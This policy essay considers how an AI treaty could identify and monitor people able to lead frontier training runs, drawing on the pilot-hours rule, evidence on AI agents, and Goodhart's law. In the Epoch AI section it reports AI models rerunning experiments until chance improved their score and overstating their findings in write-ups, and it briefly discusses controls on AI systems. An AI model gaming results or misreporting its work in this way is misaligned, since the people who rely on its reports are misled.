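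Both Colgan pilots had more than 1,500 hours by the time of the crash. The captain had 3,379 and the first officer had 2,244, according to Plane & Pilot's *Analyzing Pilot Performance*. The first officer had logged about 1,600 before she joined Colgan. The captain had about 620 when he joined, so the rule would have delayed his hiring.

Their total flight hours did not show gaps in more specific experience. The FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400*, a case study of the accident, notes that the captain had flown that type of aircraft for only 109 hours. Minutes before the crash, the first officer told him that she had never seen icing conditions before working for Colgan. Her earlier flying had been around Phoenix, Arizona. The NTSB did not find that ice had seriously affected control of the aircraft, so her inexperience with it was not the cause. But her case shows that total hours can reveal little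 about which conditions a pilot has faced.

The captain's record contained a better warning. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that he had failed several flight tests and hidden some of those failures from Colgan, and that the company had largely overlooked his poor results in its own training. None of the NTSB's 25 new recommendations after the crash set a minimum number of flight hours.

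**Costs and benefits.** The FAA estimated that requiring the certificate for first officers would cost $6.4 billion, less $2.3 billion saved through routes to the certificate that require fewer hours. Its analysis of that requirement listed "No Identifiable Accident Benefits". It expected a new training course and a qualification on the specific aircraft to cost $313 million and produce $577 million in safety benefits. The FAA could not justify the added hours on safety grounds and required them because Congress had mandated them.

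### Flight hours and training results

A series of studies has compared pilots' backgrounds with their results in airline training. One of them, *Pilot Source Study 2018* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2020), covered 9,776 pilots hired by five regional airlines between 2015 and 2018. About 89% of those who had finished or left training completed it successfully. The rate was 95.7% for pilots with 750 to 999 flight hours and 94.0% for those with 1,000 to 1,500, both significantly higher than for more experienced pilots. These two groups also needed fewer extra training sessions.

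After 2013, almost anyone hired with fewer than 1,500 hours had to come from the military or an approved degree programme. Pilots with fewer hours therefore tended to have recent, structured training, while those with more hours included older people changing careers. Completion fell from 94.6% among pilots who had graduated within five years to 55.7% among those who had graduated 31 to 35 years earlier. Age, time away from flying and the quality of training could all have contributed, so these results do not show that flying more makes pilots worse.

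The law also restricted the range of experience in the 2018 data, which contain few if any pilots with 300 hours and so cannot show how such pilots would have compared. Earlier studies included them, but their results conflicted. In the 2010 study, pilots with 501 to 1,000 hours did best. In the 2012 study, that group needed more extra training, and pilots with 1,001 to 1,500 hours did best.

The data have other weaknesses. Pilots reported their own hours, sometimes as estimates, and the researchers did not check logbooks. The airlines recorded whether someone passed or needed more training, not a score. The organisation behind the study accredits university flight programmes whose graduates did well in it. The Regional Airline Association, which represents employers who have struggled to hire pilots, cites the study in its *Mind the Gap* as evidence that pilots with more hours do worse.

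Most importantly, passing a course does not show that a pilot will fly safely for years. *Pilot Source Study 2015* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2017) states that it makes no predictions about pilots' later performance in airline service. In the 2018 study, total hours made no significant difference to whether new pilots needed unusually long supervision on passenger flights, but past failures did. The average amount of supervision rose with the number of flight tests a pilot had failed. For training runs, this suggests that a verifier would learn more from how a person's earlier runs went than from how many there were, though a record of successes would again partly reflect the team's work.

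### The case for the rule

The pilots' union ALPA (2026) still strongly supports the rule and argues that passengers should not be on board while a pilot learns the job. In an earlier submission that The Air Current describes, it pointed out that deaths in US passenger airline accidents since 2010 had fallen by 99.8% compared with the previous two decades.

Deaths fell sharply, but the hours requirement came with new rules on fatigue, pilot records, stall training and safety management, so the fall doesn't show how much the extra hours contributed. The union itself described pilot certification as part of a package whose elements work together. The FAA's failure to find a relationship doesn't prove that there is none, because fatal airline accidents are so rare that even a useful rule might have no detectable effect on the statistics.

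The rule may also have improved safety indirectly. It made qualified pilots scarce, which strengthened their position with employers. Starting pay for first officers at regional airlines was about $21 per flight hour in 2009, and two airlines later agreed to pay $90. Better-paid pilots can more easily afford proper rest and may be more willing to refuse an unsafe flight. The union's members gained financially from the rule, so the union has an interest in defending it, just as the airlines have an interest in criticising it.

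New pilots bear much of the rule's cost. AirlineGeeks' *The 1,500-Hour Rule Explained* (2025) estimates that qualifying for an airline job costs $80,000 to $100,000 or more. Some pilots build up hours by repeating the same simple flights with students, which satisfies the rule but adds less and less to their skill. *Bending the 1,500-Hour Rule?* (Werfelman, 2022) reports that Republic Airways asked to hire graduates of its own programme with fewer hours. Other regional airlines backed the request, and pilot groups opposed it.

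An AI treaty would reverse the incentive pilots have to accumulate hours, because reaching the threshold would subject people to monitoring. Both rules need a number that officials can check, and the history of the 1,500-hour rule suggests that such a number can stay in force for years without good evidence that it is the right one.

### Cases from AI companies

No controlled study has compared experienced and inexperienced leads on frontier training runs. The available evidence consists of individual cases that also differed in many ways besides the lead's experience.

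DeepSeek is the best-known case in favour of hiring inexperienced staff. Its founder, Wenfeng Liang, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that hiring experienced people makes sense for short-term goals, but that basic ability, creativity and enthusiasm matter more in the long run. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with much less computing power. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that OpenAI's o1 took about ten times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-R1.

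This shows that a company can succeed with a policy of hiring young people, but some of DeepSeek's staff may still have had relevant experience. Most of the Key Team in the Hoover study stayed to work on several large models, so they could gain experience at DeepSeek even if they had little when they joined. DeepSeek also developed R1 after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, which made the task easier.

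A well-funded company that hired many experienced leads and still fell behind would be a useful case on the other side of the comparison. Meta is the obvious candidate because it recruited heavily from its rivals in 2025, but in April 2026 Epoch AI considered it too early to judge the results. Even a poor result would have been limited evidence, since new leads may inherit a weak team, unsuitable software or a half-finished model.

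The pay companies offer shows that they believe experience is valuable. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he was describing a competitor's offers. Google's reported deal for Noam Shazeer was far larger, but it covered a whole team. Companies may also pay such sums to learn a rival's unpublished methods, attract other recruits or deprive the rival of a leader.

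AI companies also pay junior researchers well. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American companies still pay about twice as much after adjusting for the cost of living. They evidently value talented people who have not yet led anything. Employers' willingness to pay for experience is weak evidence that it predicts performance, because many employers also require it in ordinary jobs where it barely does.

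### How quickly experience goes out of date

Some of what a run lead learns goes out of date within a few years. The restarts that Meta's engineers did by hand on OPT-175B were mostly automatic by the time of Llama 3 405B, and OpenAI's newer systems have probably made detailed knowledge of the original GPT-4 software less useful.

New methods can also reduce the advantage veterans have over newcomers. Epoch AI notes that several other developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1, in 2024. Someone who had directed pretraining in 2022 and then left the field would have missed the rise of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. A researcher with one year's recent experience of it might be more useful for building a reasoning model.

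Other knowledge probably lasts longer. Nearly all large language models since 2017 have been based on the transformer, and developers still have to decide whether an improvement found in a small model will hold in a larger one. Knowing when to leave a worrying run alone, which members of the GPT-4.5 team described, does not depend on one generation of chips. A veteran might need a few months to learn new software but could still prevent a mistake that would ruin a newcomer's run.

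The pilot studies help only a little in setting a time limit. Pilots who had flown more than average in the past six months completed training somewhat more often, but only 17% of the records contained that figure, and recent flying made no difference to the number of extra sessions. The gap between recent and earlier graduates was much larger, but it does not separate the effect of fading skills from the effects of age and career changes.

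A single expiry date for all experience would therefore be crude. A treaty could let a person's status lapse sooner if their role was tied to particular hardware or software, and later if they had made the main decisions about a run's design and data. It could also restart the expiry period whenever someone returned to similar work, even on a smaller permitted run, because that work could bring their knowledge up to date.

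## How published methods and AI agents change the value of experience

Having led a large training run is a weaker credential if people can learn the same things without leading one. Leads used to learn much of their trade from expensive mistakes. Open projects now publish detailed accounts of their mistakes, and AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by writing code and using other software, can do some of the work. As these substitutes improve, an experience threshold will miss a larger number of capable people.

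### What a first-time lead had to learn

When the loss rises suddenly, as it did on OPT-175B, the lead has to decide whether to wait or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Experienced leads also check other signals, such as the size of the parameter updates. A wrong decision either way wastes work. Training a damaged model for one day on 10,000 H100s costs $480,000 at $2 an hour per chip.

A chip that fails completely is fairly easy to find because the job stops, but one that slows down is harder to spot. Because the chips wait for one another at each step, one slow chip can hold back thousands. A chip can also return wrong numbers without reporting an error, and the team may then spend days looking for a mistake in the code. Meta's report on Llama 3 attributes about 78% of unexpected training failures to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Someone who has seen such faults before has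 a better idea of what to test first.

Leads also have to predict which results from small experiments will hold at scale. Suppose a new method saves 12% of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP, 8% at 10^21 and 4% at 10^22. If the trend continues, it will save nothing at 10^23, and a team that ran only the first experiment would adopt it for no benefit. Scher cites research that found this kind of dependence on scale in several of the most important improvements to AI methods. Real results are noisier, and a team can seldom run many large tests, so someone has to decide on incomplete evidence.

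### What open projects publish

In 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, published the *Smol Training Playbook*, a book-length account of how it trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 384 H100s. The book covers architecture, data, training and post-training, including what went wrong. Training slowed soon after launch because the storage system could not supply data reliably. After about a trillion tokens, the team noticed that the model was doing worse than it should and started again. The cause was a mistake with random numbers in the code that split the model across chips. A first-time lead who reads this knows to check for the same mistake before launch.

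Some developers release nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo 2 models. Swiss universities did much the same for Apertus in 2025. An outsider can resume training from one of these checkpoints, change a setting and observe the effect, which is closer to hands-on experience than reading a report.

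Public logs also record the decisions made during training. Meta published its logbook for OPT-175B, and the Marin project has published records of its experiments, including failures. When loss spikes kept returning in its 32-billion-parameter model, the Marin team tried several remedies, then changed part of the architecture mid-run and continued training from the existing parameters.

| Model | Approximate FLOP | What the developer published |
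|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 2 × 10^23 | Playbook, code, data mixture and checkpoints |
| OPT-175B | 4.3 × 10^23 | Logbook, paper and code |
| OLMo 2 32B | 1.2 × 10^24 | Data, code and checkpoints |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | Data, code and checkpoints |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Detailed report and final parameters, but not the training data |

Apertus was probably the largest fully open run of 2025, but it used about an eightieth of the compute of that year's largest known runs and fell below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Llama 3 report describes a bigger run, but nobody can repeat it without the training data.

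Little has been published about the problems that appear only at the largest scale, such as those of training across several clusters, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Leading companies also keep most of their reinforcement learning tasks private, along with the results of large experiments that failed. Scher suggests that what outsiders can learn from the open-source community may be several months behind the frontier. That delay would be short for a government planning a secret project over several years.

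Even with good instructions, a team still has to build a working system. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) writes that creating a sound pipeline for building models takes substantial effort. Langford helped to lead AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people at Microsoft that developed code for pretraining small models and shared it with the rest of Microsoft Research. Langford knew of at least three other efforts to build such pipelines, none of which were shared in the same way. This is one researcher's account and gives no figures for the hours involved, and the teams may have duplicated work for organisational reasons. Still, it suggests that the guides had not made the job routine, even for small models at a company with many skilled engineers.

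### What agents can do on a training run

An agent can help with problems that no guide anticipated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often agents completed real tasks for the company's researchers without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

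The rate varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching runs, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, they also successfully answered 72% of technical questions and completed 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models.

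A success rate of 79% is useful to an experienced lead but risky for someone who can't tell when the agent is wrong. If a run produced 20 monitoring tasks, each with an independent 79% chance of success, the chance that all 20 succeeded would be below 1%. Many of the failures might be harmless, but somebody would have to recognise the harmful ones. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

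In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI described a change that matters more for newcomers. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Colleagues told OpenAI that agents were very good at this troubleshooting. David Luan's newcomers became useful quickly because they worked beside people who knew the lessons of earlier runs, and an agent may now supply some of those lessons. But OpenAI's agents worked with mature internal systems, and an agent in a new laboratory would have fewer past problems and solutions to search.

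### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested the ability to choose and interpret experiments, separately from the ability to code. They devised eight research tasks, including selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning a model. In each attempt, a person or an AI model described experiments in words, and a coding agent, the same one every time, carried them out on a single H100. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of chip time. At least two of the 24 recruited experts tried each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt. Their main measure is:

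compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed ÷ chip time the model needed

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average speed multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically need about 17 hours to reach a score that took an expert 40 hours. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, including their pay.

The tasks were easier than frontier research in one important way, because each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts did not try this version. Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a good result was luck. The strongest experts measured at the start how much results varied between repeated runs,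 and ignored any improvement smaller than that. A lead who skipped that check could put a worthless change into a run that costs over $100 million.

AI agents can run many small experiments, but no experiment on one H100 can show whether a result holds at frontier scale. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to a small training program in two days and kept about 20, which together made training about 11% faster. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs in which 18 models worked on a similar problem, some for as long as eight days. The company has no strong conviction that the methods the models found would scale, so someone would still have to decide which ones to test at a larger scale.

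In a harder test, Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Their methods were compared with a recent one devised by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper describing that method or had internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for its slower training and excluding gains outside the task's rules. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their findings in their write-ups.

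Two newer models had probably been trained on the paper. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the human method and scored highest, while Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to implement it after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's full text. Publishing a method therefore does not guarantee that a capable AI model can make it work.

These results are compatible because the tests measured different things. OpenAI counted finished jobs, which its own staff had chosen and defined. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how quickly a model matched a score that an expert had already reached, and known techniques were enough for that. They found no newly invented components in the 540 model submissions they classified, or in the experts' submissions. Epoch AI's task required improving on a strong existing method, so a quicker search through familiar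 options was not enough. The best results in each test also came from different models.

A secret project just to repeat an old training run would depend mostly on the first two kinds of work, where agents do best. Overtaking the frontier would still require inventive people, and a threshold based on experience with large runs already tends to miss them.

### What happens to the threshold

Suppose 150 people have led a qualifying run, and another 50 could lead one but haven't. A complete and accurate list of former leads would cover 75% of the capable people. If guides and AI agents raise the second group to 500, the same list would cover only 23%. Nobody has measured how large the second group is or how fast it is growing.

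The group's size would also depend on which agents a secret project could get. A company could refuse service to a suspicious customer, but it could not cut off someone running a downloaded model. Scher doubts that company security would stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model. An agreement that kept the best research agents out of reach would therefore help preserve the value of human experience and of a list based on it.

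By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four AI agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. One person with 16 agents might make decisions that once took a small team. The draft definition of a run lead covers this person, even if they lead agents instead of people, because it includes technical decisions that someone makes alone.

It is less clear what to do if an agent restarts a run overnight and the engineer reads about it in the morning. A treaty could attribute the agent's decision to whoever had the power to overrule it, so that a company couldn't automate most decisions and declare that nobody had led the run. But the rule would also cover people who had only approved what their agents did. They would have the credential without having learned to diagnose a failing run, and some would be false inclusions.

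However, agents could make it easier to prove what someone did on a training run. They work from written instructions, so a company that keeps the transcripts has a record of who told an agent to stop a run or change a setting. OpenAI's September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. A verifier could learn more from those interventions than from a meeting note that "we" lowered the learning rate, but would also have to check that the engineer had not pasted in a colleague's instructions.

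As agents take over more of the skilled work, the main difference between people who have led a frontier-scale run and people who haven't may be whether an employer gave them the chips. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. Twenty researchers using agents at that rate for 100 days would spend $4.8 million, about 3% of the cost of the run, so far more organisations could afford the agents than the chips.

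Companies presumably still choose capable people to direct such expensive runs, so the credential would keep some meaning. But it would increasingly identify people whom a company had trusted with a large budget, including some with no rare technical skill. It would also exclude equally capable people at organisations that could not afford the run.

### When human experts stop being necessary

Scher goes further, arguing that once AI can do the research, a project needs only compute. Most AI research has needed both human experts and compute, so a verifier could in principle stop a project by denying it either. With capable AI, a government could run many copies of a model instead, and even a complete list of human experts would not prevent this. Copies are also harder to detect than people, especially if the model is small enough to run on consumer hardware.

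For that situation, Scher considers controls on the AI systems themselves. Inspectors could monitor what models are working on, limit chips to approved models, or try to stop models capable of AI research from spreading. Intensive monitoring raises fewer legal and moral objections for software than for people. But most of these controls work only on chips the verifier knows about, so secret data centres become the main danger.

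Human experts were still necessary in late 2026. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. They developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Post-training researchers still attributed all the ideas they named to people. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, meaning it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

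METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reached a similar conclusion after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. According to its findings, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. But Anthropic's staff said AI helped mainly by assisting people, not by working alone. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a summary in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version of the findings, so outsiders cannot check how close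 the company is to that point.

Experience may remain valuable for only a short time. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' compute multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, although their final scores, regardless of compute used, were doubling only every 14.6 months. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If a treaty took effect in 2027 and kept people on a list for five years, it could still be monitoring them after a secret project no longer needed them.

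Before that point, automation might make some experts more important. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. If agents did the work of 90 people on a 100-person project, the other ten would probably be those whose judgement the agents lacked. A verifier would learn more from finding one of those ten than from finding one engineer among 100, but a government could more easily hide ten people than 100, or choose ten who had never been on a list.

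A treaty could tie reviews of its personnel rules to measured progress in automation, since a fixed date might come too late. OpenAI argues that governments should require AI companies to report such measurements publicly. The verifier would need to check them, because a company's success rate can rise just because its staff give agents easier work.

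## Comparing possible rules on a worked example

No treaty threshold is in force yet, so this section uses an invented laboratory, with all numbers invented, to compare the trade-offs of different rules.

Its technical reports credit 500 contributors. Forty people there could lead a new frontier-scale run, and the reports name 38 of them. A real verifier would not know how many such people there were or who they were, but the example needs a right answer to score the rules against.

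Two percentages measure how well a rule does. *Precision* is the share of covered people who are capable of leading a run, and *recall* is the share of capable people whom the rule covers:

precision = capable people covered ÷ all people covered

recall = capable people covered ÷ all capable people

False inclusions lower precision, and false exclusions lower recall. A rule can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, if the verifier covered only one person, and that person was capable, precision would be 100% and recall 2.5%.

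The *contributor-list rule* covers everyone named in the reports. The *title rule* covers 25 people with titles such as "pretraining lead", much as the authority test would. The *records rule*, which is closer to the decisions test, covers 60 people whose approvals, code reviews and meeting notes show that they made major technical decisions.

| Rule | People covered | Capable people covered | Precision | Recall | Wrongly covered | Wrongly missed |
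|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor list | 500 | 38 | 7.6% | 95% | 462 | 2 |
| Titles | 25 | 18 | 72% | 45% | 7 | 22 |
| Records | 60 | 34 | 57% | 85% | 26 | 6 |

The title rule has the highest share of correct listings, with nearly three-quarters of the people on its list belonging there, but it misses more than half of the capable staff. The records rule misses only six of them, though it takes far more work than reading published reports.

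### What happens once people know the rule

These scores assume that nobody changes their behavior in response to the rule. Suppose the treaty adopts the title rule, and the company renames 15 of its 25 leads "research engineer". The rule then covers only the ten remaining leads, six of whom are capable. Precision slips to 60%, which still seems acceptable, but recall falls to 15%. The verifier could estimate precision by interviewing the ten, but would have no direct way to discover that the rule now missed 34 capable people who were doing the same work as before.

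This is an example of *Goodhart's law*. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it from Charles Goodhart's remark about monetary policy, through Keith Hoskin's reformulation, to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Strathern's version, which FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* quotes, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Job titles were a fairly good guide to who led the work while companies used them to organise it, but became unreliable when they also determined whom foreign officials would monitor.

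Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, and all four could affect a list of run leads:

- **Regressional.** Any imperfect measure also picks up something other than the goal. Titles partly reflect seniority and office politics, which is why the title rule wrongly covered seven people before anyone had reacted.
- **Extremal.** A pattern that holds for ordinary cases can fail for extreme ones. Someone with lead titles on thirty runs is more likely to be an executive than the best engineer in the company.
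- **Causal.** The regulator's own action breaks the link. If a treaty ordered every laboratory to appoint a "run lead", some would hand out the title just to comply.
- **Adversarial.** Other people have different goals from the regulator and act on them, as the company did when it renamed its leads.

Employers do change job titles to suit legal rules. *Too Many Managers* (Cohen, Gurun and Ozel, 2023) examines a US law that exempts companies from paying overtime to managers who earn above a threshold. Just above that threshold, the use of managerial titles rose almost fivefold, and some front desk clerks became "Directors of First Impression". The paper estimates that companies avoided about 13.5% of compensation costs for each such manager. An AI company would deflate titles rather than inflate them, but that is just as easy. However, the practice was more common where workers had weaker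 job alternatives, and AI researchers have excellent ones. Some would object to losing a title that helps their careers, though others would be glad to lose it if that kept them off the list.

A numerical score can fail too. In Colombia, families received a poverty score from 0 to 100, and urban families scoring 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) found that after local officials learned the formula, the number of families fell abruptly just above 47. Household surveys with no benefits attached showed no break there. In most cases the recorded answers produced the recorded score, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers rather than the total. A verifier who only rechecked a company's arithmetic would miss this kind of cheating.

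**Why some evidence is harder to change.** Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model the problem as a game with two moves. The rule-maker publishes a rule, and then each person decides whether to alter their data, at some cost, to get a better result. People alter it only if this costs less than the better result is worth to them. For a personnel rule, this means:

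evade if cost of evasion < burden of being covered

Renaming a job costs almost nothing, so even light monitoring might prompt it. Keeping the best engineers out of technical decisions could ruin a run worth $100 million. To bring the records rule down to the same 15% recall, the company would have to hide the decisions of 28 of the 34 capable people it covers. It could stop keeping notes, but its own engineers would then have trouble working out why they had changed a setting. Under the formula, heavier duties also make evasion more worthwhile, so a rule that works when the duty is an occasional interview may fail when it is a travel restriction.

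**Whether to keep the rule secret.** A verifier could not rely on keeping the threshold secret to prevent all this. Hardt and colleagues argue that secret rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from the results. Here, companies would quickly compare which of their staff had received letters. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) also points out that people who do not know the rule will still change whatever they think it measures.

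How much less reliable a rule becomes when it is made public also depends on the evidence it uses. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, using a phone app that paid participants if their phone use made them look, for example, like high earners. When participants could see how the formula worked, ordinary formulas performed 23% worse on average, while formulas that allowed for how easily people could fake each behaviour performed about 8% worse. Participants found it easier to change the calls and texts they sent than those they received. By analogy, evidence that many colleagues called an engineer whenever a run failed should count for more than her own description of her job. The analogy is imperfect because an employer can coach all those colleagues at once, which nobody did for the phone users.

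### Four evasions and what to do about them

Titles can be too vague to use even where nobody is trying to evade a rule. According to Anthropic's *Join the team*, the company's research and engineering hires all share the title "Member of Technical Staff", so a title rule would not help there. Where titles do distinguish roles, a treaty could judge people by the titles and duties they had on a fixed date before the rule was published. In the invented laboratory, this would restore the original list of 25, because the company could not rename a 2025 job without altering old payroll files and emails.

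This protection weakens over time. If five of the forty capable people leave the laboratory each year and five newly capable people replace them, then after four years as many as twenty of the current forty would have become capable after the reference date, and even a perfect list from that date could miss them. A reference date is therefore useful for creating the initial list, but keeping the list current requires another method.

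A company gains less from rotating its leads if the rule adds up each person's time across runs. A treaty could also require the company to name a responsible lead before each large run starts and to report any change within a week. The lead would sign the declaration, and false statements would carry penalties like those for the financial certifications that Scher takes as a model. Interviews about specific decisions could expose a figurehead, but even honest declarations would identify few people. Eight runs with one named lead each would cover at most eight of the forty capable people, or 20%, compared with 15% under the weakened title rule.

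A developer could instead keep each run just below the compute threshold, or hide the large run. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a developer that trains a model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses it to teach a smaller model that stays below. Counting unreleased runs prevents this only if the verifier can find them. Two measures from MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* would help: rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers, and inspections of suspicious or randomly chosen sites.

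A second, lower threshold would help detect runs that stop just short of the first. The treaty could require a company to report the size of any run above half the main threshold and who led it, without making that person a covered person. The verifier could then look for clusters of runs just below the main threshold, as Camacho and Conover did with scores in Colombia. They had about 18 million records, though, and there may be only a few dozen frontier-scale runs in the world, so statistics alone would seldom show whether a company was avoiding the rule. Three runs in a year at 97% of the threshold would still be a good reason to ask questions. The treaty should also forbid sizing a run to avoid the rule. Otherwise the practice would be legal, and a whistleblower would have no violation to report.

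The simplest way for a company to evade a rule based on credits is to stop publishing names. A treaty could require the company to give the verifier a confidential list of names whatever it publishes, and give every employee the right to a dated statement of what they did on each run. Many engineers would want this statement for their next job application, so they would have reason to insist that it describe their work fully. But if the engineer and the company both wanted to hide the role, they could agree on a vague statement.

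### Points, panels, tests and tiers

A points system combines several kinds of evidence, so a person can lose one kind and still be covered. For example, a treaty could give four points for a lead title on a qualifying run, three for records of major decisions and two for work on at least two qualifying runs, and cover anyone with five or more. An engineer who meets all three conditions has nine points. If the company removes her title, she has five and is still covered. A figurehead who has a lead title on one run and meets neither of the other conditions has four points and is not covered.

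The weights are hard to justify. Someone who made all the important decisions on a single run, but had no title, would get three points and escape the rule, although a secret project might want that person most. Colombia's poverty score was also a points system, built from answers about utilities, housing, education and family members. Points probably make evasion take more work, but the people entering the data still have to be honest.

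An expert panel could handle cases that don't fit any formula, such as an engineer who solved a problem no one else could. It would work best as a second stage. Suppose a panel reviews the 60 people covered by the records rule and correctly clears 20 of the 26 who are not capable, but wrongly clears four of the 34 who are. Of the 36 people still covered, 30 are capable. Precision rises from 57% to 83%, and recall falls from 85% to 75%.

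Qualified panellists would be hard to find. Most people who can judge this work are colleagues or competitors of the person under review, and each government would suspect the other's nominees. China already makes similar judgements for its own purposes. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that Chinese agencies require some AI professionals to get approval before going abroad. People familiar with the matter said the authorities choose whom to list by assessing each person's importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer. It was unclear which roles or levels of seniority the list might eventually include. A treaty panel should avoid such uncertainty by publishing its criteria and giving written reasons that the person can challenge.

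A **practical test** would not depend on records, but people who would face monitoring for passing could fail on purpose, as they could in a job knowledge test. The test could give a candidate two days to diagnose a failing run, using real logs with the answers removed. People understate things when an honest answer may hurt them. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, in order to look poorer.

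Examiners can catch clumsy attempts to feign ignorance. Someone who knows nothing should get about 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions right by guessing. The chance of getting 30 or fewer is roughly 1 in 25,000, so such a score suggests that the person knew the answers and avoided them. This method would not catch someone who knew the answers but chose at random.

A high score is therefore good evidence of ability, but a low score is very weak evidence that someone lacks it. This makes the test useless for identifying people who don't want to be covered, or for removing them from the list. It could work for people who want to pass, such as engineers applying to direct permitted training runs. Anyone who passed would get the job and become a covered person, even if they had never led a run.

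**Tiers.** A treaty can impose different duties on different people. If all 60 people covered by the records rule are also among the 500 contributors, the laboratory could have an upper tier of 60 and a lower tier of 440. The upper tier would contain 34 of the 40 people capable of leading a run, and the lower tier would contain four. People in the upper tier might report job changes and attend an interview every six months, while those in the lower tier might give one interview and keep their contact details up to date. The treaty would still cover 38 of the 40, and the lower tier, where fewer than one person in a hundred could lead a run, would avoid the heavier duties.

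Companies might try to get people into the lower tier, which is less conspicuous than removing them altogether. The verifier could move people between tiers based on interviews, and should also interview a random sample of the lower tier.

### What each mistake costs

Whether 26 false inclusions are too many depends on what happens to the 26 people. Let *k* be the cost of missing one capable person divided by the cost of wrongly covering one other person. If every mistake of the same kind costs the same, then, counting a false inclusion as 1:

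total cost = people wrongly covered + *k* × people wrongly missed

| Rule | Total cost | *k* = 1 | *k* = 20 | *k* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor list | 462 + 2*k* | 464 | 502 | 862 |
| Titles | 7 + 22*k* | 29 | 447 | 4,407 |
| Records | 26 + 6*k* | 32 | 146 | 1,226 |

The title rule has the lowest weighted error when *k* is below about 1.2, the contributor-list rule when *k* is above 109, and the records rule between those values. The panel's review would be worth having only if *k* were below five, because it spares 20 people but misses four more. Once the company has renamed its leads to evade the title rule, that rule's weighted error becomes 4 + 34*k*, which is lower than the records rule's only when *k* is below about 0.8.

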